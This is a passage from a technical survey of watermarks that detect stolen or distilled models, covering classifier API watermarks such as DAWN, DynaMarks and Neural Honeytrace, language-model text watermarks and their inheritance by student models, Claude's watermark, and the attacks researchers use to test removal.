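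Checking many trigger sets is practical. For the Caltech256 model, checking one set takes a quarter of a second on a single graphics processor, and checking 100,000 takes seven hours.

### A worked example, and who gets the wrong answers

Suppose an attacker sends 100,000 different images to a ten-class model with $r_w = 0.5\%$. DAWN marks about $100{,}000 \times 0.005 = 500$ of them. If the test tolerates 50% mismatches, a suspect model fails to clear itself when it gives at least 250 of the 500 secret answers. A model that guesses uniformly would give about 50. With $i$ counting the mismatches, the chance that such a model reaches 250 by luck is

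$$P = \sum_{i=0}^{250} \binom{500}{i}\, 0.9^{\,i}\; 0.1^{\,500-i} \approx 5 \times 10^{-113}$$

Testing a million trigger sets of this size raises it to about $5 \times 10^{-107}$.

The assumption of uniform guessing is especially doubtful for DAWN. DAWN takes its wrong answers from the classes that the model rated most likely, and an independent model may rate the same classes as likely. But with 500 marks, even if an independent model matched each secret answer with a probability of 30% instead of 10%, its chance of matching at least 250 would still be below $10^{-20}$.

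Measurements on real models also suggest that the 50% threshold is safe. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), a systematic test of eleven watermarking schemes, checked 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models against 100 random DAWN keys, each with 100 triggers. It estimated that an unmarked model would match more than 16.4% of the triggers only 5% of the time. With uniform guessing, that cutoff would be about 15%. However, the version of DAWN tested in *SoK* assigned the wrong labels at random, and shuffling only the most likely classes might produce more accidental matches.

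A more serious risk is that the attacker needs fewer queries than the owner expected. Szyller and colleagues derived the rate of 0.109% for CIFAR-10 from an attack with 100,000 queries. Lukas and colleagues needed only about 5,000 to extract a good CIFAR-10 surrogate, because they had suitable images and started from a network trained for another task. At a rate of 0.109%, 5,000 queries contain about five marks, and a model that guesses uniformly has a 0.9% chance of matching at least three of them. At 0.5%, they contain about 25, and the chance of matching more than half falls to less than one in five million. That is low enough if the owner already suspects one account, but if the owner checked a million trigger sets of that size, the chance that at least one matched by luck would be about 15%.

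Raising the rate protects against such an attacker but gives every other customer more wrong answers. An honest customer who sends 100,000 images at $r_w = 0.5\%$ also receives about 500 falsified answers. Resending an image returns the same wrong answer as long as the key and the model stay the same. An owner who can tolerate 0.1% of answers being wrong may not be able to tolerate 0.5%, and the formula doesn't determine what rate is acceptable.

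### Repeated and nearly repeated queries

DAWN keeps its marks hidden by requiring that a repeated query always get the same answer. Szyller and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know the right answer and trusts the API's, so the attacker can't recognise a single wrong answer in isolation. But if the same image came back as "truck" on Monday and "car" on Tuesday, the attacker would know that something was wrong and leave the image out of the training data. A keyed hash meets the requirement without any record of earlier queries. Changing the key would violate the requirement, because some repeated queries would then get new answers.

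Hashing creates a new problem with nearly identical images, because changing one pixel changes the whole hash and DAWN then decides independently whether to mark the image. Chakraborty and colleagues criticise DAWN for this because an attacker can send several close copies of an image, of which perhaps one gets a false label.

Suppose the attacker sends three versions of each of 100,000 images and keeps the majority answer. The probability that at least two of an image's three versions are marked is $3 \times 0.005^2$, or about 0.0075%. The surrogate's training data would then contain at most seven or eight wrong labels instead of 500. The attack triples the number of queries, which may be expensive if the API charges for each one.

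Szyller and colleagues foresaw this problem and proposed that DAWN hash a coarse description of the image, taken from a middle layer of the protected model, instead of the image itself. The description records only whether each of the layer's features is above or below its median for the training data. A slightly altered image should produce the same description, and therefore the same hash and the same wrong answer. The attacker cannot compute the description without the model. But an honest customer who photographs the same object again would probably get the same wrong answer too.

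They tested the remedy only on handwritten digits, using 10,000 images, 121 of them marked, and ten slightly altered copies of each. Depending on the size of the alteration, 74% to 93% of the copies of marked images kept both their description and their underlying prediction. Another 4% to 14% kept the prediction but changed description, which would have exposed the mark. The experiments in the table above hashed the images directly instead of using the remedy, so they don't show how well DAWN works with it.

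Independent tests suggest that the remedy is not enough. Lukas and colleagues included a similarity check of this kind in their version of DAWN. They then sent each image several times with random changes such as cropping or flipping, and trained the surrogate on the average answer. Of all the attacks they tried on CIFAR-10, only this one removed DAWN's watermark while keeping the surrogate's accuracy within five percentage points of the original's. Cropping an image can move many of the model's internal features across their medians without changing its prediction, and a change in any one of the recorded features changes the hash. The description can therefore be less stable than the prediction, although Szyller and colleagues had argued that it should hold up equally well against such changes.

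Xu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Honeytrace*, found the same weakness on four datasets. When the attacker averaged the answers to altered copies, the share of DAWN's secret answers that the surrogate reproduced fell from 49% to 6% on CIFAR-10, and from 45% to 0.2% on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs in 200 classes. The surrogate's accuracy hardly changed on CIFAR-10 but fell from 74% to 68% on CUB-200. Xu and colleagues describe their DAWN only as flipping labels at random, so these figures may apply only to a version without the remedy. The starting figures also look too low, because Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker sent half of all queries and seem to count marks on everyone's queries, whereas DAWN keeps a separate trigger set for each customer. Even so, these problems do not easily account for such a steep fall.

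Near-duplicates help the owner during verification. DAWN's triggers are images that the thief once sent, so the thief has them all and could give evasive answers when one comes back. The thief can find an exact match in about 30 to 44 milliseconds, so Szyller and colleagues suggest adding noise to the triggers before the test. With moderate noise, all six surrogates still gave more than half of the secret answers, and finding the nearest match among 100,000 ImageNet photographs took over seven seconds. That delay is a weak defence now, because standard approximate search over stored image features can handle a collection of this size in milliseconds.

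### Shifting probabilities instead of labels

Chakraborty and colleagues designed DynaMarks for models that run on customers' own devices, where the owner never sees the queries and cannot record a trigger set. DynaMarks leaves the winning class alone and moves some probability away from it. For each class $i$, the owner secretly chooses a range $(\alpha_i, \beta_i)$, a range $(a_i, b_i)$ and a list $V_i$ of selection probabilities for the classes. If class $i$ wins with a probability $p_i$ between $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$, DynaMarks draws an amount $\Delta p$ uniformly from $(a_i, b_i)$, draws a class $j$ according to $V_i$, and makes the change

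$$p_i \leftarrow p_i - \Delta p, \qquad p_j \leftarrow p_j + \Delta p$$

In the experiments, DynaMarks altered only answers with a top probability above 0.9, and it moved between 0.01 and 0.19 of probability away from the top class. That class therefore kept at least 0.71, and no other class could rise above 0.29, so accuracy stayed the same on all three datasets: 90.72% on Fashion MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), 84.98% on CIFAR-10, and 92.40% on a ten-class version of ImageNet.

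To check a suspect model, the owner sends it ordinary test images and collects the probabilities it returns. For images of each true class $i$, the owner compares the spread of probabilities given to each class $j$ with those from the original and the altered model:

$$\eta = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \mathrm{JSD}\big(D^{org}_{ij} \,\Vert\, D^{sm}_{ij}\big)}{\sum_{i,j} \mathrm{JSD}\big(D^{alt}_{ij} \,\Vert\, D^{sm}_{ij}\big)}$$

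The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how different two distributions are. $D^{sm}$ comes from the suspect model, $D^{org}$ from the original model without alterations, and $D^{alt}$ from the original model with alterations. If $\eta$ is above 1, the suspect resembles the altered model more closely than the unaltered one, and the owner treats it as a copy.

The surrogates' ratios were above 1 on every dataset, whatever share of the training images the attacker had. DynaMarks gives different answers to repeated queries, so Chakraborty and colleagues also simulated an attacker who sends each image 100 times and averages the results. The ratio was still 2.52 on Fashion MNIST, 2.56 on CIFAR-10 and 1.80 on ImageNet. Averaging removes the random part of the change but not its expected value. The winning class still loses nearly 0.1 on average, and the other classes gain it in the secret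 proportions.

A simpler attack, in which the attacker keeps only the winning class and discards the probabilities, should work better. The watermark never changes the winning class at these settings, so the attacker gets the same labels as from an unmarked model, and no trace of the watermark can reach the surrogate. The attacker loses the information in the probabilities and probably needs many more queries, but doesn't need to know anything about the secret parameters. The owner also cannot run the test on a suspect service that returns only a class.

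The evidence on false accusations is thin. Chakraborty and colleagues trained one innocent model per dataset, using half of the original training data, and the models scored 0.19, 0.54 and 0.58. They chose the threshold of 1 after seeing their experimental results, and unlike DAWN, the method has no formula for the probability of chance matches. With these settings, the mark also resembles label smoothing, a common training technique. $V_i$ gives one class a probability of 2/11 and each of the others 1/11, so on average DynaMarks takes a little confidence from the top class and spreads it almost evenly. An honestly trained model that used label smoothing might score above 1, and an owner should test some of these models before relying on the ratio.

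### Marking answers by their resemblance to a trigger

Neural Honeytrace, by Xu and colleagues, combines the composite triggers of MEA-Defender with marking at the API. The owner keeps a set of spliced images but does not train the model on them. When a query arrives, the system compares its features in the model's last feature layer with those of the spliced images and computes a similarity $s$ between 0 and 1. It then mixes the model's scores for the query, $l_{ori}$, with reference scores for a secret target class, $l_{ref}$:

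$$l_{mix} = (1 - s^{\alpha})\, l_{ori} + s^{\alpha}\, l_{ref}, \qquad \alpha > 1$$

The more a query resembles the triggers, the more the system shifts its answer towards the target class. The system also replaces some answers with the target class, with probability $s^{\beta}$, so that the pattern appears even in hard labels. A surrogate can learn this relationship from the answers even if the attacker never sends a trigger, and it then tends to give the target class when the owner shows it a real trigger. Because the watermark does not change the original training, the owner can replace the triggers without retraining the model.

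This design is much more resistant to averaging answers across near-duplicates. Similar images have similar features and receive similar changes, so averaging doesn't cancel the mark. On CIFAR-10, surrogates gave the target class for 69% of triggers after the averaging attack and 48% when the attacker trained on hard labels. Across ten combinations of querying method and attack, with all attacks taken from earlier work, the lowest rate was 37% on CIFAR-10 and 26% on the bird photographs.

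Detecting a surrogate at 26% is practical. Xu and colleagues list 590 test queries for a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, although their formula as printed gives about 1,180. They also list 6.7 million queries for DAWN, but this comparison is not meaningful because a DAWN trigger set contains only as many inputs as the owner marked.

In the main tests, the attacker queried the CIFAR-10 model with photographs from another dataset, and an average of 59% of triggers gave the target class. That average fell to 29% when the attacker used CIFAR-10 images instead. The system weakens the mark when the model is very confident, to spare honest customers, but this also helps an attacker who has such images. Honest customers still lose some accuracy on harder tasks. The protected bird classifier scored 80.1%, about two points less than the same classifier with a weight watermark. The attacker lost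 far more accuracy, with the best surrogate reaching 55%, compared with 74% when DAWN protected the model.

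## Marking a language model's text and finding the mark in a distilled copy

A language model's answer can run to thousands of tokens, and at many points several next tokens would work equally well. The owner can mark the text by letting a secret key influence which one the model picks. This leaves a slight statistical preference spread over the whole text, and the answers can stay correct. A response watermark for a classifier, by contrast, has to alter the one short answer that each query gets.

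### How a key steers the next word

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a sampler draws one. Suppose the model has written "The morning was cold and" and gives 50% to "grey", 30% to "wet" and 20% to "windy". A green-list watermark feeds the key and the last few tokens into a pseudorandom function, which behaves like a coin toss but always gives the same result for the same input. The toss makes each token in the vocabulary either green or red. The sampler then adds a fixed amount $\delta$ to the raw score of every green token, which multiplies its weight by $e^{\delta}$. If only "wet" is green and $\delta = 2$, its weight rises from 0.3 to 2.22, and its probability becomes

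$$\frac{2.22}{0.5 + 2.22 + 0.2} \approx 76\%$$

Anyone who has the key can recompute the lists and count the green tokens. In unmarked text, about half should be green. If 130 out of 200 are green, the probability of getting a count that high by chance is less than one in 50,000. The drawback is that the mark changes what the model writes. It now chooses "wet" 76% of the time instead of 30%.

Other schemes avoid this distortion by changing only the source of the randomness. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest, Gumbel-max sampling. From the key and the preceding tokens, the sampler computes a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1 for each token $v$, and picks the token with the largest value of $R_v^{1/p_v}$, where $p_v$ is the model's probability for it. Suppose "grey", "wet" and "windy" have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their numbers are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3.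 The values are then 0.36, 0.70 and 0.002, so the sampler writes "wet". Over many different contexts with these probabilities, it would still choose "wet" 30% of the time. But the chosen token tends to have a high $R_v$, and the owner can check for that later.

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, uses a tournament instead. The key and the preceding tokens give each token a series of coin tosses, one per round. In each round, two candidates drawn from the model's probabilities meet, the one whose coin shows 1 beats one whose coin shows 0, and a random draw settles ties. Writing $g_v$ for the coin of token $v$, one round changes its probability to

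$$p'_v = p_v\Big(1 + g_v - \sum_u p_u g_u\Big)$$

If only "wet" shows 1 in the first round, its probability rises from 30% to 51%, while "grey" falls to 35% and "windy" to 14%. If "wet" and "grey" both show 1 in the second round, they rise to 58% and 40%, and "windy" drops to 2%. Because the coins are fair, each token keeps its original probability on average. To detect the mark, the owner recomputes the coins and tests whether the tokens in a text show 1 more than half the time.

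DeepMind also proposed a trained classifier as a detector. Sander and colleagues, who work at Meta on a competing scheme, reject it because its scores come with no guaranteed false-positive rate, which an accuser would need in court. They also could not reproduce its published results.

All of these schemes need more than one plausible next token. After "The capital of France is", a good model is almost certain of the next token, so the key has almost no influence on it. Mathematics and code contain many such points, so they carry less of the mark per token than an essay does.

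### Why a student inherits the mark

A student can learn even a distortion-free watermark, because such a watermark preserves each token's original probability only on average over many contexts. In any one context, the key favours the same tokens every time. Suppose the words "we can now" appear 500 times in the answers an attacker collects, and the unmarked model would have continued with "write" in 200 cases. If the key favours "write" after those three words, it may follow in 300 cases instead. The student learns to predict the text it is given, so it learns the higher frequency. The attacker sees nothing odd, because "write" is a sensible word there and the attacker doesn't know the unmarked frequency.

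Researchers call this inherited trace radioactivity. It depends on repetition, so the length of the context matters a lot. A particular sequence of three tokens recurs far less often than a single token, which gives the student fewer chances to learn which tokens the key makes more likely after that sequence.

To turn the bias into a p-value, the owner scores the student's choices with the key. For Gumbel-max sampling, the score over $T$ tokens is

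$$S = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln(1 - R_t)$$

where $R_t$ is the keyed number of the token the student chose. For a model that never learned from the marked text, the $R_t$ are effectively random, and each term averages 1. The total then follows a known distribution, the gamma distribution, with mean $T$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{T}$. The p-value is the probability that such a model would score at least $S$. Over a million tokens, an average of 1.005 instead of 1 is already five standard deviations too high, which happens by chance about once in three million tests. A bias far too small to notice in any single answer can therefore be strong evidence in bulk.

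The calculation assumes that the scored tokens are independent, so the owner has to discard repetitions. The same context and token always produce the same score, so counting the pair a hundred times would give one chance result a hundred times its proper weight. A student model can also copy a favoured token from earlier in the text it is continuing, which is not evidence of how it was trained.

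### TextSeal's two keys and its distillation test

With a fixed key, Gumbel-max sampling always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and the model can get stuck repeating itself. TextSeal (Sander et al.) therefore uses two keys and picks one at random for each token, by default the first 90% of the time and the second 10%. The detector has no record of which key produced which token, so it computes the score under both and adds the two scores with weights 0.9 and 0.1. This multiplies the strength of the test, measured in standard deviations, by $\sqrt{0.9^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.91$. Neither key changes, so TextSeal is still a static watermark.

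The mark had little effect on quality except in code. In 6,000 pairs of marked and unmarked answers, human judges called 79% a tie and split the rest almost evenly. At the lower of two sampling temperatures, average accuracy on twelve benchmarks was 70.6% with and without the mark. For code, Sander and colleagues mention a drop of one to two points, but their figures show a drop of 3.7 points on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, at both temperatures. The extra failures came from answers that left out a line importing a standard library. The program's logic was right, but the omission would still annoy a customer.

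For the distillation test, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, wrote step-by-step solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems. It did this with each of three watermarks (Gumbel-max, TextSeal and SynthID-Text), all using a three-token context, and once without a watermark. The researchers kept the complete, correct and non-repetitive solutions and trained a 3-billion-parameter student, Qwen2.5-3B, on each set. They then fed each student its own training texts, recorded its most likely token at each position, and scored those predictions with the watermark key.

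All three marks carried over to the student models. For TextSeal, the p-value was $2.1 \times 10^{-84}$ with every token weighted equally and $3.7 \times 10^{-110}$ with more weight on positions where the model had a real choice of token. Gumbel-max gave a stronger signal per token, but a smaller share of its solutions passed the quality filter (40%, against 47% for TextSeal), so its student had less training data. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 64.5% before distillation to 79.9% with TextSeal, 75.2% with SynthID-Text and 75.5% without a mark. Watermarking therefore did not make the stolen answers less useful for training.

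Computing these p-values requires unusually good access. The verifier needs the texts the student trained on and the student's prediction at each position. This is feasible if the suspect publishes its model's weights and the owner has kept logs of the suspicious account, but not if the suspect runs a closed service that returns only finished text.

### Finding the mark in a closed model

An earlier detector for closed models generates text from the suspect model and scores only the tokens whose preceding context also occurs in a sample of the teacher's marked text. If none of those contexts recur, it has no tokens to score. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026), also from Meta, proposes a test that uses the whole text.

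They trained one student on marked solutions and an otherwise identical one on unmarked solutions, then compared how far training had moved each student's weights from their starting point. Most of the movement was the same, since both had learned mathematics, but the marked student's weights had also made a small additional shift. Moving those weights a short way along that shift destroyed the watermark, while much larger moves in the direction of ordinary learning left it detectable. The name describes the marked student's position in a basin that is long in the direction of ordinary learning and narrow in the direction of the shift. They mapped this basin for one student and one key.

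A verifier of a closed model cannot see its weights, so the method estimates this shift from text, in three stages.

The first stage converts text into directions in the parameter space of a probe, a small model that has never seen the watermark. For each of 1,900 answers from the suspect, the verifier computes the gradient, the small change to the probe's parameters that would make the probe more likely to write that answer. It then averages these gradients. It does the same for each set of fresh answers from the teacher, which generates one set under the real key and one under each of 999 decoy keys. The owner draws the decoy keys in the same way as the real key but has never used them to serve customers.

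At this point all the directions look alike, because they mostly reflect how any model writes out a solution to a mathematics problem. In the second stage, the verifier collects text from 43 unrelated models, finds the 100 directions in which their gradients vary most, and removes these from every average, so the remainder should depend more on the key.

The third stage compares the suspect with each key. The similarity $S(k)$ is the cosine of the angle between the suspect's remaining direction and that of key $k$. The verifier then ranks the real key, $k^*$, among the $M$ decoys:

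$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{j : S(k_j) \ge S(k^*)\}}{M + 1}$$

The p-value is $p = 1/1000$ if no decoy scores as high as the real key, and $p = 5/1000$ if four do. Nothing makes a model that never learned from the marked text resemble the real key more than a decoy, so each rank is equally likely. The test therefore gives a false-positive rate without assuming how the similarities are distributed, but with 999 decoys $p$ cannot fall below $1/1000$.

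Chang and colleagues tested this on 1,200 students of a single teacher. The teacher was the same model that Sander and colleagues used, and the watermark was TextSeal. The students came from 24 existing models with between 135 million and 8.2 billion parameters, 50 students from each. Each student trained on about 1,900 solutions. The table gives the share of students detected at two false-positive rates.

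| Context that sets the key's choice | Watermark Basins, at 1% | Watermark Basins, at 0.1% | Earlier detector, at 1% | Earlier detector, at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 86% | 79% | 52% | 29% |
| Two tokens | 78% | 66% | 29% | 12% |
| Three tokens | 65% | 45% | 7% | 1.3% |

The new test also worked for other watermarks. For SynthID-Text, it detected the watermark in 100%, 98% and 78% of students at the three context lengths, with 50 students per length and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. These students were all trained from Qwen2.5-3B, which learned the task well, so the figures are comparable to TextSeal's results on that model, not to the averages in the table.

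Many of the students that the test misses failed to learn mathematics, but some did learn it. Chang and colleagues argue that the misses are mostly of the first kind, so a thief can escape detection only by giving up the stolen capability. However, students of Qwen3-8B-Base solved 87% of the GSM8K problems with the three-token watermark, and the test caught only 24% of these students at the 0.1% rate. When gpt-oss-120B was the teacher, the students reached 77% accuracy and the test caught 30%. In the one-token setting, the earlier detector caught 88% of the Gemma-2-2B students, while the new one caught 7%. An owner would therefore benefit from running both detectors, with a correction for testing twice.

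### What weakens the test

A thief can weaken the watermark signal without knowing it exists. API customers can often set the sampling temperature, and a low temperature makes the model choose its most likely tokens more often, so the key has less influence on the choice. Lowering the teacher's temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 reduced detection of the three-token mark at the 0.1% rate from 88% to 22%.

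Detection also depends on how much of the student's training text carries the mark. With a three-token context and a false-positive rate of 1%, Chang and colleagues detected over 90% of students when at least 75% of the training texts were marked, but did no better than chance when 10% or fewer were. The companies that US agencies accused in September had allegedly drawn on four families of models. If a student were trained on equal amounts of text from all four, only a quarter of its data would carry any one owner's mark. Chang and colleagues trained their students through low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a small add-on to the weights. Detection rose from 16% with the smallest add-on to 100% with one of the larger ones, the default in the other experiments.

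The verifier has to test a model on problems close to those it learned from, so a negative result on other problems doesn't rule out distillation. All the students had learned from mathematical solutions in one collection. On new problems from that collection, under a neutral instruction, the test detected 96% of them with a one-token context and a 0.1% false-positive rate. It detected 3% on GSM8K, which is also mathematics, and none on programming problems.

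Routine changes to a student after distillation differ widely in how much they weaken the mark. Storing the weights at lower precision (8-bit quantization) or pruning 10% of them lowered detection by at most three percentage points in any setting of the main comparison. Harsher compression made the mark harder to detect, but it also made the student worse at mathematics. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, logic puzzles or instruction following, the test still flagged every student at a 5% false-positive rate. But these groups contained only 10 to 20 students, and the training was light. It moved the weights roughly 10 to 100 times less than the fine-tuning described next. A developer's full reinforcement-learning run might change the weights more.

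That fine-tuning used 1,900 unmarked solutions to programming and science problems, the kind of further training a developer might do anyway. The new test detected every student with a one-token watermark before the fine-tuning, but only 3% afterwards at a 5% false-positive rate, which is no better than chance. The earlier detector still detected 39%. The students' mathematics scores also rose by 4.8 points. After fine-tuning on mathematics in several languages, the new test detected 33%.

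Chang and colleagues conclude that the mark disappears from the text but remains in the weights. They rely on the test with full access, which still detected 92% or more of the fine-tuned students at the 5% rate. But they concede in an appendix that this shows only that the students remember their training texts. On texts the students had not trained on, the test's detection rate fell by 41 to 87 points. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues propose several further ways to remove the mark deliberately, starting before the student is trained.

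### False accusations and the choice of key

The ranking test guarantees its false-positive rate only on average over randomly drawn keys, but the owner of a static watermark uses a single key. Chang and colleagues therefore measured how often each of 1,000 keys falsely flagged models that had not been trained on the watermarked text, using 43 models at three temperatures each. At a nominal rate of 5%, the median key flagged 4.3% of the model and temperature combinations. One key in ten flagged 9.9% or more, and the worst flagged between 23% and 26%, depending on the context length. Some of this spread is due to chance, since the worst of 1,000 keys with a true false-positive rate of 5% would probably still reach about 13% on a sample this small. The rest suggests that some keys happen to resemble the way ordinary models write.

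If the owner uses a fixed key, an unlucky random choice of that key affects every accusation they make. The owner can reduce this risk by testing the key on unrelated models before using it, and can present the results in any dispute. However, 129 cases are too few to confirm a false-positive rate as low as 0.1% for one key.

One advantage of this kind of test over a trigger set is that the verifier sends the suspect ordinary mathematics problems, so a thief who logs them learns nothing about the key. However, the owner must produce the teacher's answers under the real key and the decoys, and a court would need some assurance that the owner chose the key beforehand. A dated commitment like the one Adi and colleagues use for trigger sets could provide that assurance.

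A positive result means that the suspect model learned from text marked with this key. It doesn't show who collected the text or whether they broke any terms. A developer might have used a public dataset that somebody else generated with the teacher. Stray marked pages in a large collection of web text are a less likely explanation, because the test found nothing when 10% of the data carried the mark. However, those experiments used far less data than a commercial model does.

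### Marks in the weights, in behaviour and in scores

The owner can also train a token preference into the model itself. In *WoE Wrote It?*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) do this for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, or experts. They train a few secretly chosen experts to favour a fixed green list. After distillation into an ordinary model, they detected the mark in 79% to 81% of cases. A table in the paper lists green-list sampling as a mark that does not survive distillation, which seems to contradict Chang and colleagues, who detected it in student models. The results differ because te Lintelo and colleagues assume that the attacker has stolen the weights and runs them with an ordinary sampler, so the text never carries a sampling mark. An attacker who distils through the owner's API gets marked text.

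Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026), in *Asking Back*, mark the model's conversational habits instead of its choice of tokens. A hidden instruction makes the teacher end its answers with a question about what the user intends to do. In a first trial, 450 of 452 answers from a student trained on such text ended in a question mark, compared with 23 from a student trained on ordinary answers. In the main experiment, 63 students from three model families showed the habit at 89%, 81% and 45% of the teacher's rate. A version that marked only about a fifth of the training answers also transferred to students.

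A habit of ending answers with a follow-up question may survive some rewording that would scramble a token watermark, but anyone reading the answers can notice the question and delete it. The habit is also weak evidence alone, because many chatbots ask follow-up questions. Yang and colleagues avoided this confusion by using student models with no prior training as assistants, but a real suspect model would usually have had such training.

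Neither kind of mark helps if the student is never trained on the teacher's text. A developer can have the student write its own answers, have a stronger model score them, and train the student on the scores. *Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the mark in the scores. The scoring model is secretly set to favour one of two equally good options on several features, such as single or double quotation marks, or top-down or bottom-up programming. It adds 5 points out of 100 to a good answer that uses the favoured option and subtracts 5 from one that uses the other. Over many rounds of training, the student comes to use the favoured options more often.

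In the two settings with a full detection test, all eight marked students scored higher than each of 100 reference models trained without the marked scores, and none of 40 models from other families crossed the threshold. The secret pattern is one of only 16, because it uses four features. The strength of the evidence depends on how well the reference models represent what an innocent developer might have built.

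### The watermark in Claude

Text watermarks are now in commercial use. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) compared seven AI companies and found that only Google used one. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would carry one too. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), it is a version of SynthID-Text and is meant to comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark by region.

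Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models that carry the mark. By December, the list included several models released before August. The mark covers text from the API and from the cloud companies that resell Claude, which are the routes a distiller would use. For six older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the mark may be unreliable if the customer changes the temperature or related settings. Anthropic offers its detector only to selected organisations, such as regulators, researchers and the media, and describes a detected mark as "not fully conclusive".

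Anthropic now serves text with a keyed watermark of a kind that student models have inherited in experiments. A student trained mostly on that text could plausibly carry enough of the watermark for Anthropic to detect, though the strength of the signal is hard to judge from outside. According to the announcement, the key works together with "a few words that come before", so the experimental results for three-token contexts are a better guide than those for one-token contexts. The experiments also used full reasoning traces, which companies with closed models have begun to withhold.

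The announcement describes a detector that estimates whether Claude had a part in writing a given text. It doesn't mention distillation or report any test on a student model. Showing that another company's model learned from Claude is a different task that needs a procedure like that of Chang and colleagues, with its own measured rate of false accusations.

Even a convincing match would not identify the account that collected the answers. Anthropic says that the mark and its key contain nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation, whereas DAWN's trigger sets identify the customer who sent the queries. Anthropic would have to find the account from other records, like those behind its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which describes the fraudulent accounts, proxy services and unusual volume and structure of prompts in three campaigns. Such records could show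 who collected the answers, and the watermark could show that a particular model was trained on them.

The watermark also came too late for much of the alleged copying, which had begun by late 2024. PPC Land's *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products* notes that providers need not retroactively mark text generated before 2 August 2026. Tests for the watermark will not detect copying in a model trained only on that earlier text.

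Anthropic refers to "our key" in the singular but does not say whether it has replaced the key or plans to, so outsiders cannot tell whether the watermark is static or dynamic. If the key is fixed, a company that collects answers for a year trains its student model on one consistent set of preferences, as in the experiments that detected the mark.

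## Testing a static watermark against removal

Designers of classifier watermarks often test them only against an attacker who trains a surrogate. A real thief can also modify the surrogate before offering it to customers, and because a static watermark relies on a single secret, the thief can study that secret for as long as the service runs. A test that leaves out these advantages will pass many weak watermarks.

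### What a fair test gives the attacker

A fair test uses an adaptive attacker, one who knows the watermarking method, because researchers publish their methods and an insider can leak which one a company chose. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2021) tested an adaptive attacker who knew how the owner makes trigger images but had neither those images nor the training data. They also ran non-adaptive attacks for comparison.

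The attacker also needs some clean data, meaning ordinary inputs without triggers. How much to allow is a matter of judgement, because an attacker with plenty of correctly labelled data could train their own model and would have no reason to steal one. Lee and colleagues gave the attacker half of a standard test set. Lukas and colleagues allowed correct labels for at most a third of the training data.

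Lukas and colleagues did not limit the attacker's computing power, but they compared the time each attack took with the time needed to train an unmarked model from scratch. On a single graphics processor, this training took one hour for CIFAR-10 and 100 hours for ImageNet. Their approach seems right, because an owner cannot stop a thief from renting more processors, but an attack that takes longer than training from scratch is a smaller threat.

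A successful attack must also leave the model useful. Lukas and colleagues counted an attack as a success only if it pushed the watermark score below the level the owner needed to make an accusation and reduced accuracy by no more than five percentage points. They let both the attacker and the owner choose their best settings, so that a scheme would not fail just because it was badly configured.

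### How time helps the attacker

An attacker with more time can collect more marked answers and do more work on a finished surrogate. Changing the key can help the owner with the first problem but not the second.

An attacker may be able to see a pattern in ten thousand answers that is too faint to see in a hundred. Changing the key makes the attacker start again, but this protects the secret only if the key changes before the attacker collects enough answers.

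The owner cannot change a surrogate once an attacker has trained it. Suppose the attacker trains one in March on answers marked with key $K_1$, and the owner switches to $K_2$ in April. The surrogate keeps whatever trace of $K_1$ it picked up and has no trace of $K_2$, so the owner still has to test it with $K_1$. Any removal method that worked on it in March still works in April, and the attacker can keep trying to remove the watermark for as long as the surrogate is worth selling.

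Unlike researchers, who can measure the watermark success rate after each removal attempt and stop when it is low enough, a thief working offline without the key has to guess how much accuracy to give up. A detector that anyone can query would remove the need to guess.

### The 2021 tests of classifier watermarks

Lukas and colleagues tested eleven schemes, including the backdoor method of Adi and colleagues, entangled watermarks and DAWN, and none withstood every attack. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could remove each watermark while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy. On ImageNet, removing the entangled watermark lowered accuracy by three points, and removing any of the others lowered it by at most two. No single attack removed all eleven watermarks, but combinations of attacks did.

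Extraction alone removed most of the watermarks. Entangled watermarks survived when the attacker trained a surrogate from scratch, but not when the attacker started from a network already trained for another task. On CIFAR-10, starting from a pretrained network also cut the number of images needed by about three quarters, so an attacker who only wanted to save effort would have removed the watermark unintentionally. ImageNet models were harder to copy, and a successful extraction needed at least 500,000 images.

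These tests somewhat favored the owner because they allowed a false-positive rate of 5%. An owner going to court would want a much lower rate, which requires a higher threshold, and an attacker could more easily push the watermark below that threshold.

Lee and colleagues tested eleven trigger-set schemes on five datasets, which gave 55 marked models. Their attacker already had the model file. In the adaptive attacks, the attacker generated imitations of the owner's triggers and used them to make the model unlearn the real triggers, or to keep a new surrogate from learning the real triggers.

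Knowing the method sometimes helped the attacker a lot. One scheme uses pictures unrelated to the model's task as triggers. On CIFAR-10, a surrogate made without knowledge of the scheme gave the secret answer to 95% of these triggers, compared with 9% for one made by the adaptive attacker. With triggers made by adding noise to photographs, further training left 99% of the secret answers in place when the attacker did not know the method, and 4% when they did. But the imitations were not always good enough. For traffic signs with a pattern stamped on them, the adaptive attack left 54% of the watermark, while the simpler attack left almost none.

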